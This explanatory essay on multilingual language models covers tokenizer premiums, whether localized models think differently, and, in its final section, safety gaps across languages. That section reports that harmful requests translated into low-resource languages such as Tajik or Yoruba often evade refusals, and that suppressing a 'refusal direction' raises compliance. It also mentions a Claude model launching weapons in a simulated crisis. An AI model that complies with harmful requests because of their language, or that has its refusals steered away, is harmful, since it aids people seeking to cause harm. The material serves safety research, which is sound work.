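Text in major European languages still takes noticeably more tokens than the same text in English. In Serval's measurements, French took from 1.31 times as many tokens as English with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer to 1.58 times as many with Llama 3's. Breton and Corsican took about twice as many. Across all 124 translations, the median ratio was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The choice of model makes a large difference for some languages. Khmer took 2.43 times as many tokens as English with Gemma 3 and 14.32 times as many with Tekken.

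English no longer always needs the fewest tokens. For the same text, Simplified Chinese needed 0.95 times as many tokens as English with DeepSeek's tokenizer and 1.03 times as many with Qwen3's. It needed fewer tokens than French with six of the seven tokenizers.

A low premium doesn't guarantee a low token count, however, because it compares a language with English in the same tokenizer. Claude's latest tokenizer had a French premium of 1.45, close to the middle of the range. But it split Serval's English texts into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. It split the French texts into 122,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 for Tekken. Comparing two providers' prices per token can therefore be misleading even for English. Prices also differ by more than most premiums do. In an example by Arimbur and colleagues, a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month with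 GPT-4o costs 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. With Sarvam 105B, the Odia version would cost about 5,100 rupees.

Serval, Câmara, and Arimbur and colleagues all work for companies that develop their own tokenizers or language models, which Câmara declares as a conflict of interest. Their employment is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, but anyone can repeat most of the counts because nearly all the tokenizers are public.

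### Why the same language gets different premiums

All four studies measured GPT-4o's tokenizer, so differences between their results for one language must come from the texts or the calculation:

| Language | Python help, Roy and colleagues | News, Serval | Wikipedia, Arimbur and colleagues | Universal Declaration, Câmara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.56 | – | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
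| Tamil | 2.09 | – | 1.98 | 2.31 |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.43 | – | 1.19 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | – | – | 3.14 |
| French | – | 1.36 | – | 1.32 |
| Chinese | – | 1.26 | – | 1.13 |

Bengali explanations of code keep English terms such as "TypeError", which take few tokens. When Roy and colleagues counted only the 62 texts in which at least three quarters of the letters were Bengali, the premium rose to between 1.79 and 2.11, depending on text length. English terms therefore probably explain Bengali's low figure in the table. They can't explain why Hindi's premium is higher in this collection than in any other. Averaging ratios may contribute to Hindi's high figure, since a third of the texts are short phrases.

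The choice of translation also affects the premium. Câmara got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the declaration with the same tokenizer. Roy and colleagues had speakers check only the Bengali and Hindi versions. For Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba, they used machine translations and inspected them for obvious errors. Petrov and colleagues warn that FLORES-200 may favour English because it contains many English names and institutions.

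These effects are usually modest, so they are unlikely to explain why Câmara's Vietnamese figures differ so much from those of Petrov and colleagues. With GPT-4's tokenizer, he reports a premium of 4.45 and they report 2.45, though their French figures, 1.58 and 1.60, agree closely. The difference may come from how the text stores accents. Unicode can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate marks, which can take extra tokens. This might also have raised his figure for Yoruba, which uses many marks. Until someone checks the files, his Vietnamese premiums are unreliable.

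### Vocabulary share, script and word structure

In the toy example, the premium arose because the training text contained so little Swahili. Serval tested this explanation by training tokenizers of 50,000 tokens on the proceedings of the European Parliament and varying only the share of French. The premium was about 1.82 with no French and fell to 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. A moderate share of the training text was therefore enough for most of the benefit, at least for a language that shares an alphabet and many words with English.

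To separate the effect of script from that of language, Arimbur and colleagues used Wikipedia text that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters took 0.40 times as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari, its usual script. It took 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.76 times as many with the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. Devanagari thus needs more tokens than Latin letters only when the vocabulary has few tokens for it. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports an especially sharp drop in token count for Tamasheq, a Berber language, when its text is in Latin letters instead of Tifinagh.

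Using the Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a language a low premium, though. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, uses it and still had premiums between 1.78 and 2.06 with all nine tokenizers. Yoruba also uses it, but adds tone marks and underdots that are rare in English-heavy training text.

Languages also need different amounts of text for the same content. Serval split the French premium into two factors:

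$$\frac{\text{French tokens}}{\text{English tokens}} = \frac{\text{French characters}}{\text{English characters}} \times \frac{\text{French tokens per character}}{\text{English tokens per character}}$$

For GPT-4o, this is 1.18 × 1.15, or 1.36. The French news texts were 18% longer than the English ones regardless of the tokenizer, while the second factor ranged from 1.11 for Tekken to 1.33 for Llama 3. The split is only arithmetic, since a tokenizer could offset longer text with longer tokens.

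### Premiums in tokenizers for a single language

Vocabulary share does not fully explain the premiums, because they remain when every language has its own tokenizer. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Even with the same vocabulary size, training method and amount of text, tokenizers for different languages needed very different numbers of tokens for the FLORES-200 sentences.

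They first looked for properties that correlated with high token counts. The best predictor was how many tokens the training text and the test sentences had in common, which explained 24% of the variation between languages. This suggested that some languages had unsuitable training text, so the team trained new tokenizers for seven languages with high counts, using text with matching content in English. Counts changed by only about 1% on average, so training text was not the main cause. Ahia and colleagues had also found in 2023 that differences remained when tokenizers learned from translations of the same text.

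Spaces were more important: their share of a text explained 16% of the variation. Most BPE tokenizers split text at every space before they merge anything, so no token can contain parts of two words. A language that uses many short words therefore needs at least one token for each, however large the tokenizer's vocabulary is. At the other extreme, a single word in Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus", and a word that specific is unlikely to get its own token.

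When Arnett and colleagues let tokens extend across spaces, average token counts fell and differed less between languages. Giving every language a larger vocabulary also lowered the counts but didn't make them significantly more equal. Giving each language a different vocabulary size did make them significantly more equal, because some languages need a larger vocabulary than others to reach the same compression. Neither letting tokens cross spaces nor varying vocabulary size by language eliminated the differences due to text length and bytes per character.

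### Why reading bytes does not remove the premium

Some models avoid a learned vocabulary altogether. ByT5 reads text byte by byte, and CANINE reads it character by character. Neither can favour English through its merges, since it has none. But the number of bytes or characters that a language needs for the same content then becomes its premium:

| Language | Bytes (ByT5) | Characters (CANINE) |
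|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Bulgarian | 1.89 | 1.04 |
| Burmese | 3.51 | 1.24 |
| Shan | 3.94 | 1.42 |

Bulgarian text has about as many characters as English, but it is longer in bytes because each Cyrillic letter takes two. Burmese and Shan also take more bytes because they combine three-byte characters with many separate marks. Splitting text into characters instead of bytes treats languages more equally, but English text is then about three times as long as Chinese. Both methods lower the highest ratios of other languages' token counts to English's, partly by breaking English into much smaller pieces. They also produce long sequences in every language, which developers adopted byte-pair encoding (BPE) to avoid.

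Other designs start from bytes but group them more evenly. MYTE replaces the long byte strings for meaningful parts of words with shorter codes, but it needs a list of those parts in advance. MAGNET learns to predict where to divide the text, using a separate component for each script, and combines the bytes in each piece before the main model processes them. Arnett and colleagues mention a proposed replacement for UTF-8 that would give every character the same number of units. It would remove the disadvantage of scripts that use three bytes per character, but languages would still differ in how many characters they need to express the same content.

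### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could make room in the vocabulary for other languages without splitting English text into many more tokens. The last tokens added to a vocabulary are rare, so removing them has little effect. Petrov and colleagues calculated that with only a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, English text would need just 10% more tokens. They propose training one tokenizer per language and then merging them, always adding the next token for the language with the highest premium. Arnett and colleagues' results suggest that this would work only if the individual tokenizers had different vocabulary sizes.

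A tokenizer designed for a few languages can do very well for those and badly for others:

| Tokenizer | Built for | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baracoda FR (Serval) | French and English | 11.5% fewer tokens than Tekken in French, 3.7% fewer in English | 30% more than Tekken in Spanish, 38% more in German |
| Sarvam-1 | Indian languages | Premiums of 1.07 for Marathi and 1.14 for Hindi | Premium of 7.41 for Urdu; 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English |
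| Sarvam-30B | Indian languages | Premiums from 1.21 to 2.50 in all 25 combinations | A vocabulary of 262,144 tokens |
| Tucano | Portuguese | Premium of 1.21 for Quechua, against 1.59 for the best general tokenizer | Replaces up to half of the text in some other scripts with a marker for unknown characters |

Sarvam-30B's tokenizer treats many scripts fairly evenly, but its vocabulary is almost four times as large as Sarvam-1's, and every extra token adds a row to the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. Câmara notes that Tucano's advantage for Quechua may come partly from spelling conventions that Quechua shares with Portuguese.

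Aiming only for a low premium can also hurt speakers of one language while barely helping speakers of the other. When Serval increased the share of French far enough, the premium dropped to about 0.75, mainly because English text took more tokens, and French speakers gained very little.

Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult because the model has learned a starting list of numbers for each token in the old vocabulary and would have to learn new lists for the new tokens. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary with a simple method, and the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. The model would still need further training before it could use those tokens. National models built on foreign weights often keep the original tokenizer. Sarvam-M, for example, produces the same token counts as Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral.

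Providers could change their prices more easily than their tokenizers. They could use a fairer tokenizer just to calculate the bill, but the model would still be slower and fit less text in some languages. Charging by the character wouldn't be fair either, since Burmese needs about four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same content.

Lower premiums are less certain to improve answers. None of the four studies from 2026 measured answer quality, and Arnett and colleagues trained no language models. They cite an experiment in English that found no relationship between compression and performance. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which models were less accurate in languages whose words split into more tokens. But such languages usually also have less training text, which could explain the lower accuracy. Arnett and colleagues also raise the possibility that text can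 be compressed too much. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it does less computation on the same content when there are fewer tokens.

### Does tokenization affect internal processing?

Tokenization evidently affects the early layers. The tokenizer for Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had been trained on equal amounts of five languages. In the graphs, the first layers, up to layer 3, mainly put these words back together. When a word wasn't split, the first layer sometimes already linked it to its translations. Splitting also weakened the connections to the groups of features that mattered most for the answer. Harrasse and colleagues think this partly explains why the models did worse in Arabic, but they used only one tokenizer, so we can't tell how much a better one would help.

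The fragments are often not meaningful units. Arimbur and colleagues measured how often tokenizers split Hindi and Marathi words at the boundaries between stems and endings. Even with the best tokenizers, only about a third of the splits fell on such a boundary. A model that receives arbitrary pieces has to learn which combinations form a word before it can use the word's meaning.

It is less clear whether tokenization affects how much English appears in the middle layers. In Wendler and colleagues' repetition task, English did not appear before Chinese, perhaps because every Chinese word was a single token. Such a word has its own row in the unembedding, so the logit lens can detect it directly. If a word is split into several tokens, researchers have to look for the first one, such as "fl", which could begin many other words. The target language might then be harder to detect in the middle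 layers, even if the model processes it the same way.

However, English came before the same Chinese words in the translation and missing-word tasks, and Estonian behaved much like Chinese in the repetition task even though nearly all its words were split. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to be the main factor. A better test would compare single-token Chinese words with multi-token ones of similar meaning and frequency.

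A high token premium is not by itself evidence of an English pivot. Roy and colleagues calculated their premiums without running a model. Harrasse and colleagues' models all used the same tokenizer, so Arabic has the same premium in the model trained on 90% English text as in the one trained without English. Similarly, DeepSeek's premium of 0.95 for Chinese doesn't show that the model works in Chinese internally. High premiums and English readings in the middle layers may often occur together, because training text that is mostly English can cause both.

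## Whether localized models think differently

A localized model is one built or adapted for a particular country, language or culture. Some people hope that a model made in Japan or India will not only speak the local language but also think differently from an American one. The English in the middle layers seems to count against this, since a Japanese model that works through English might be local only in its wording. Whether it does depends on what "thinking differently" means and on how much of a localized model is local.

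### Hui's argument for technodiversity

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology at Erasmus University Rotterdam, argues that technology itself can differ between cultures. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) contrasts the view that technology is a human universal that extends the body and stores memory outside it with the view that each culture's picture of the cosmos makes some techniques possible and constrains others. On the second view, "there is no one single technology, but rather multiple cosmotechnics". He defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities".

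Hui's example is a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Chinese text, who has used the same knife for nineteen years because he guides the blade through the gaps beside bones and tendons instead of cutting them. The butcher credits the Dao, the way of things, rather than his tool or skill. The duke who hears this says he now knows how to live. Hui uses the story to show a technique that makes sense only as part of an idea about living well. He thinks every non-European culture should work out the history of its own technical thought.

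Hui (2020) argues in *For a Planetary Thinking* that diversity of thought, which he calls noodiversity, depends on diversity of technology: "Both biodiversity and noodiversity are conditioned by technodiversity." He criticises multiculturalism that reduces culture to rituals, customs and cuisines while everyone uses the same technology. He also recalls a remark by the historian Arnold Toynbee about the nineteenth century, when Asian countries imported Western technology believing it was a neutral force they could master with their own thought.

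Neither essay discusses language models, but the criticism applies to them too. A company that takes a foreign model and trains it in Marathi and local manners is also treating the technology as neutral. In *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more*, an interview with the Basque magazine Argia, Hui agreed that artificial intelligence currently has no diversity, but doubted that more data would help much. He gave the example of face recognition that fails on black faces, which developers try to fix by collecting more pictures of them.

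By this standard, even a model with Japanese in its middle layers might not count as different. LLM-jp is the same kind of network as Llama-2, also trained to predict the next token. National ownership wouldn't satisfy Hui either. He says planetary thinking is not nationalist, and he distances himself from traditionalists and from those who refuse modern technology.

It is less clear what would satisfy Hui. The organisers of *Intelligence and Technodiversity*, an ICI Berlin symposium with Hui, point out that his latest book, on AI, mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity. One of their topics is whether embedding spaces, the numerical spaces in which models represent words, could support non-Western cosmologies. That question is closer to what researchers can test, though a model could represent a cosmology accurately without being an instance of a different cosmotechnics.

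### Fluency, judgement and concepts

The claim that a localized model thinks differently conflates at least three things: how well the model speaks the language, whether its judgements suit the place, and whether it draws different conceptual distinctions.

Fluency is weak evidence of the other two. In the calque tests, Swallow did best in Japanese despite the English in its middle layers. Hui (2023) writes in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* that ChatGPT appears to have mastered the syntax and semantics of different languages, "but not yet the content". Proverbs are an example of this gap. In a 2024 study by Liu and others, summarised by Schut and colleagues, models often struggled to reason with proverbs or use them in conversation, and seemed to have memorised them more than understood them.

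Locally apt judgements might concern whether a guest should refuse a gift at first, or whether an employee may correct a manager in public. To test a model on such questions, researchers have to decide which local people to compare its answers with. This choice matters because a model that matched the average Indian answer could still be a poor fit for most Indians. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports his view that norms differ even within a single country, and that we cannot outsource judgement to machines.

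Conceptual difference is the most demanding of the three. A model draws its own distinction if it treats two cases differently where another model treats them the same, even when the task doesn't involve naming them. Two people can agree on what a gift is but disagree about whether to refuse one. Similarly, a localized model could give thoroughly Japanese advice using the same concepts as an American model.

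### What each kind of localized model inherits

Developers can localize a model at several depths:

| Method | What the developers change | What they take over |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions and examples the model reads | The tokenizer and all the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, using a comparatively small set of examples | The tokenizer and most of what the weights encode |
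| Further training | The weights, using billions of tokens of local text, and sometimes the vocabulary | The starting weights, as far as the new text leaves them intact |
| Training from scratch | The tokenizer, the weights and the mix of training text | The general design, and whatever foreign text is in the mix |

Câmara, who develops models himself, argues that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine most of what matters about it. He writes that the label "national" or "sovereign" implies a model conceived, built and governed locally, but most such models are foreign ones with some local data added. According to the studies he cites, fine-tuning changes style and format with very little data but is a poor way to add knowledge, because models learn new facts slowly this way and make up more answers as they learn them. A fine-tuned model can also inherit memorised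 text, hidden behaviours and the original licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Câmara includes "how it thinks" in this inheritance, by which he means associations, cultural defaults and opinions. Of the three claims, this mostly concerns the one about judgement. But he measured only the tokenizers. He also proposes eight tests that a buyer can run without seeing a model's weights, such as counting tokens or checking whether the model continues well-known texts word for word. None of them covers customs, opinions or concepts, so a buyer who ran all eight still wouldn't know whether the model's judgements were local.

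A tokenizer isn't a reliable guide to where a model's weights came from, either. Token counts from Arimbur and colleagues show that Sarvam-M uses Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer, but a developer could borrow a tokenizer and still train new weights. Developers can also change the tokenizer and build on existing weights. Swallow started from Llama-2's weights, but its developers changed how it tokenizes Japanese, and Zhong and colleagues give its vocabulary as 43,176 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2.

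Swallow also shows why fine-tuning and further training should be considered separately. Its further training on 100 billion tokens was enough for Japanese to appear in the middle layers. Câmara's argument about small amounts of local data may therefore not apply to Swallow, even if it is right for many national models.

Prompting can alter a model's judgements a great deal without changing its weights. In the simulated nuclear crisis described earlier, a Claude model launched weapons far less often when it reasoned in Japanese than in English. The experiment didn't compare the model with Japanese people, so it doesn't show that the decisions it made in Japanese were typically Japanese. Tam and colleagues found that models did better on tasks about culture when they reasoned in the user's language, which suggests that a foreign model may contain more knowledge about a place than it shows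 in English.

### From English words to English thought

The sceptical argument about localized models goes roughly like this:

1. When a localized model processes its own language, the logit lens finds English words in the middle layers.
2. A hidden state that decodes to an English word has English content.
3. The later layers only translate that content into the local language.
4. Local training improves the translation but leaves the content as it was.

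It would follow that the model expresses English thoughts in local words.

English words appear in Llama-2 and Swallow, but they are nearly absent when LLM-jp repeats Japanese words or completes Japanese sentences. So the argument doesn't apply to every localized model, even if the rest of it is sound. Local training can also change the middle layers, as it did in Swallow.

The step from English words to English content is harder to defend. Take the French verbs "savoir", for facts, and "connaître", for people. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for knowing and another that is positive for facts and negative for people. Let the unembedding row for "know" be (1, 0), the row for "savoir" (0.7, 0.7) and the row for "connaître" (0.7, −0.7). These invented numbers give the following scores:

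| Hidden state | "know" | "savoir" | "connaître" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), knowing a fact | 10 | 9.1 | 4.9 | "know" |
| (10, −3), knowing a person | 10 | 4.9 | 9.1 | "know" |
| (10, 10), a fact, after later layers strengthen the difference | 10 | 14 | 0 | "savoir" |

The lens decodes both of the first two states as "know", even though they differ in a distinction that French requires and English does not. It would also decode (10, 0), which lacks that distinction, as "know". An English readout is therefore compatible with either English or French content.

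Wendler and colleagues suggest that a bias towards English could make a model favour English metaphors and grammar, or affect how it reasons about time and emotion. This is possible but needs separate evidence. In the table, "know" ranks first because its row lies along the knowing axis, and this doesn't affect whether the model distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing a person.

### Why a shared space need not be neutral

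Features that are active in English, French and Chinese may still reflect a particular culture. Evidence for shared representations therefore doesn't show that English does no harm in the middle layers, or that localized models would have nothing to add there.

A shared system can suit some users better than others. A booking form that requires a first name and a surname is the same for every passenger, but it is a nuisance for an Indonesian with only one name. A model could likewise use the same features for every language and have them capture mainly the distinctions that English marks.

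Training gives a reason to expect this. A model keeps a feature if it improves predictions often enough to justify the capacity it uses. In Llama-2's training text, a distinction that helps only with Chinese would be relevant to about one token in 770, while a distinction that English makes could be useful in nine tenths of the text.

How much gets lost this way depends on the distinction. English uses one verb for "I know that he left" and "I know him", but different words follow it, so separating knowing facts from knowing people helps even a model trained only on English predict the text. The relative age of brothers is more likely to be lost. English speakers often say "my brother" without saying whether he is older or younger, whereas Chinese has separate everyday words for the two.

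Most of the evidence for shared representations comes from meanings that translate easily. Lindsey and colleagues swapped "small" for "hot", and Dumas and colleagues used things that are easy to draw. Separately trained monolingual models also arrange meanings similarly, but researchers measured that with translated sentences, which contain only what both languages can express. These studies could find a large shared space and still miss distinctions that their test material left out.

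The languages a model is trained on seem to shape its concepts, since a second language shifted models' English concepts in *Double Trouble*. This makes it more plausible that local training changes more than vocabulary, although a concept can shift without the model gaining or losing a distinction.

### When does the school year start?

Zhong and colleagues looked for cultural content directly, using a small set of questions whose answers differ by country. In their example, a Japanese prompt asks in which month the new school term starts in Japan. Months are numbered in Japanese, so the right answer is 四 (four, for April). In the United States, the usual answer would be nine, for September.

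Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens to examine all three models, each of which had 40 layers. In Llama-2, the middle layers decoded mostly to September or "nine", and 四 (four) appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, 九 (nine) appeared once, at layer 36. In LLM-jp, 九 never appeared, though other numbers did in the early layers, probably as noise. Zhong and colleagues conclude that knowledge from a model's main language strongly influences its predictions on such questions.

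This result is more informative about content than the appearance of "flower" before 花. A lens that merely favoured English vocabulary would return "four", which is also English, so something in Llama-2's middle layers favours the wrong month.

The result also conflicts with the idea that the later layers only translate. If they did, Llama-2 would have translated "nine" as 九 and given the wrong answer. A fixed step like the one that turned Swallow's English words into Japanese can't turn nine into four, so Llama-2's later layers must also have corrected the answer.

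The wrong month is probably not specifically American, however, since schools in China, France and Russia also start in September. Llama-2 may begin with the most common answer in the world and adjust for Japan a few layers later. Asking the same question about Japan in English would help to check this. If "nine" were still the leading answer in the same layers, the conflict between English and Japanese would explain little of the error. An even better test would use a question with a more distinctively American answer, such as the temperature at which water boils, which is 212 degrees in everyday American use and 100 almost everywhere else.

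Swallow's one error fits the explanation poorly too. English usually peaks around layer 25 in that model, but the wrong month appeared 11 layers later, when the answer should have been shifting to Japanese. Because Zhong and colleagues give no totals for the set, we can't tell how often any of the models made this kind of error.

Even if the pattern holds up, it concerns facts rather than concepts. Japanese and American parents would give different dates for the start of school, but they have much the same idea of a school term. The test is most relevant to local judgement, where the final answer matters more to users than what happens in the middle layers. All three models were trained on enough text about Japan to make the question fairly easy. For a country that rarely appears in the training text, the later layers might lack the information to correct the answer.

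### Language and thought in people

The idea that a model's main language could shape its concepts resembles linguistic relativity, the hypothesis in psychology that the language people speak influences how they think. Few researchers now defend the strong form, which holds that people can't form a thought their language can't express. Researchers are still studying the weaker form, which holds that a language makes some distinctions quicker or more habitual for its speakers.

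Wendler and colleagues cite three studies from this field. Núñez and Sweetser (2006) examined the speech and gestures of Aymara speakers in the Andes, for whom the past lies in front and the future behind. Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips (2003) described an experiment on grammatical gender in which German speakers, whose word for "key" is masculine, tended to call keys hard or heavy, while Spanish speakers, whose word is feminine, tended to call them golden or little. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) studied colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, and linked it to emotional meaning.

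These findings are open to dispute. Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch tried to repeat the experiment with adjectives and did not get the original result. The Aymara gestures are hard to attribute to language alone, because people who share a language usually also share customs and surroundings.

It is also uncertain how far the comparison extends to models. People learn about brothers and keys through direct experience, while a language model learns mainly from text, which could make it more dependent on the distinctions in that text. But a multilingual model learns from text in many languages, which could reduce its dependence on any one language. Researchers can test the effect of language more directly in models than in people, because they can train two models that differ only in the languages of their training text.

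### A test with brothers and loans

Wendler and colleagues suggest experiments on colexification, where one word covers several meanings. For example, English uses "brother" for both 哥哥 (older brother) and 弟弟 (younger brother), while the Chinese verb 借 can mean either "borrow" or "lend". The 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues would be a good place to start, because they differ only in their mix of training languages.

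One possible experiment would give a model a Chinese prompt saying that Ming is two years older than Hua, followed by an unfinished sentence about what Ming is to Hua. A second prompt would be the same except that Ming is younger. Researchers would copy the hidden state at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and note where the answer changes from 弟弟 (younger brother) to 哥哥 (older brother). If it changes at a layer where the lens still shows "brother", the hidden state must contain information that the English word leaves out. The model would then be using a concept that isn't English, even though the lens shows an English word.

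A failure to change the answer would be harder to interpret, since the meaning might not have reached the last position yet. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as changing a brother into a sister, a difference that both English and Chinese mark. Suppose the copied state changes "brother" to "sister" from layer 6 but "younger" to "older" only from layer 10. The model would then resolve the distinction that English marks well before the one it doesn't. If that gap were wide in the model trained on 90% English and absent in the one trained without English, it would be good evidence that English had shaped the concepts themselves.

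To find out whether localized models think differently, researchers would also have to check which distinctions the models represent when the task doesn't require them. The texts could mention which brother is older but ask about something else, such as where the brothers live. Researchers could then measure the distance between the hidden states for older and younger brothers, and between those for borrowing and lending. If training language shapes concepts, models trained on more Chinese should separate the brothers more, while models trained on more English should separate borrowing from lending more. A model that was better overall would separate both pairs more, so models would have to differ in which pair they separate more to show a difference in concepts rather than ability.

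Two distinctions are too few for a conclusion. Any model that follows a story about a loan has to keep track of who ends up with the money, whatever verbs its language has. Researchers would need dozens of such word pairs, matched for how common the words are and how they split into tokens. The 12-layer models may also be too small to work out who is older. Llama-2 and Swallow could serve as a larger pair of models, since Japanese also has separate words for older and younger brothers, 兄 and 弟. But Swallow has had more training than Llama-2 and has a larger vocabulary, so a difference between the two would be harder to trace to the Japanese text alone.

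## Safety behaviour in languages other than English

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and they do most of this training in English. If languages share a space of meanings inside a model, the model should also refuse these requests in Swahili or Tajik. The multilingual safety gap is the difference between a model's safety behaviour in English and in another language. How this gap varies between languages therefore gives more evidence about what they share in the middle layers.

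A model may comply with a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, or refuse a harmless one. It may also misunderstand the request and write something irrelevant. A separate filter that screens requests and answers may miss harmful text, and a grader, a model that marks the answers in a safety test, may mark them wrongly. These failures need different remedies, but a single score often combines several of them.

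### How large the gap is

In 2023, researchers found that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were translated, especially into low-resource languages, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). Some of the more recent figures come from governments. Institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the tests to February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

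The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and human annotators checked them and made the final decision. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

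The gap varied by subject. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to these attempts only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, by about 8% in one model and 14% in the other. Canada's annotators found unacceptable answers no more often in Cantonese than in English, but the Cantonese test did not include attempts to override instructions.

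University researchers found much larger differences in smaller models. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. They translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to decide whether the model had refused. These are some of the shares it did not refuse, in per cent:

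| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Yoruba was the only language in this set with very few resources for language technology, so Ivanova (2026) added three more such languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and checked the translations by hand. She found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of the prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers doesn't explain this order, since Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million.

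Both studies call these figures compliance rates, but a model can fail to refuse without giving any harmful help. In the governments' test, one answer to a Telugu question about whether a certain man was someone's biological parent instead described a village in the United States and a career in film. A classifier that detects only refusals would count such an answer as compliance. For Belarusian, Ivanova also reports a separate attack success rate of 16%, so perhaps a third of the "compliant" answers were not harmful. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik may include even more nonsensical answers, because the model presumably writes those languages less well.

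All these models date from 2024, so we can't infer from their results how large the gap is in the latest commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports high rates of harmless responses and very little needless refusal. However, an overall rate can hide a large gap between languages. If a test were 95% English and 5% Swahili, a model that failed on 1% of the English requests and 20% of the Swahili ones would have an overall failure rate of only about 2%.

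### What each hypothesis predicts

To refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, a model has to work out what the request means, recognise the harm and turn that recognition into a refusal. If it recognises harm in a shared concept space, training in English should teach it to refuse in every language. Most failures should then occur in languages the model reads poorly, where it should also do badly on harmless tasks.

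If a model's recognition of harmful requests is tied to language, it could read Japanese well and still comply with harmful requests in Japanese until its developers trained it to refuse in that language. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless question about the same subject would be a good way to distinguish this explanation from poor reading. If the model answers the harmless question correctly but doesn't refuse the harmful request, poor reading can't be the main problem.

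We would expect much the same transfer of refusals from an English pivot as from a shared space. If a model converted a Yoruba request into English, it would apply the refusals it learned in English. We therefore can't use successful transfer to decide between the two hypotheses. Failures can be informative, though, because a request fully converted into English should produce the same internal signs of refusal as an English one.

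### A refusal direction that many languages share

Wang and colleagues looked for those internal signs. For each language, they averaged a model's hidden states over 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction, a steering vector like those in the earlier experiments.

Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B's hidden states reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from nearly 60% to 28% in Yoruba. Suppressing the direction increased compliance. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one, whereas the topic vectors of Schut and colleagues generally worked best when they came from English text. For refusal, English seems to have no special status among languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

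However, languages may share only the last step, refusal, and not the recognition of harm that precedes it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, and they describe their refusal direction as downstream of the recognition of harm. Adding this direction pushes the model towards refusing whether or not it has recognised harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strengthening such a direction makes a model refuse even harmless instructions. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The similarity between languages therefore applies to cases in which refusal works, and it doesn't show that the model recognises harm equally well in every language.

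To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a prompt's average distance from the others in its own group, harmful or harmless, and $b$ is its average distance from the other group. If $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.2. These are the averages over all the prompts in five languages:

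| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

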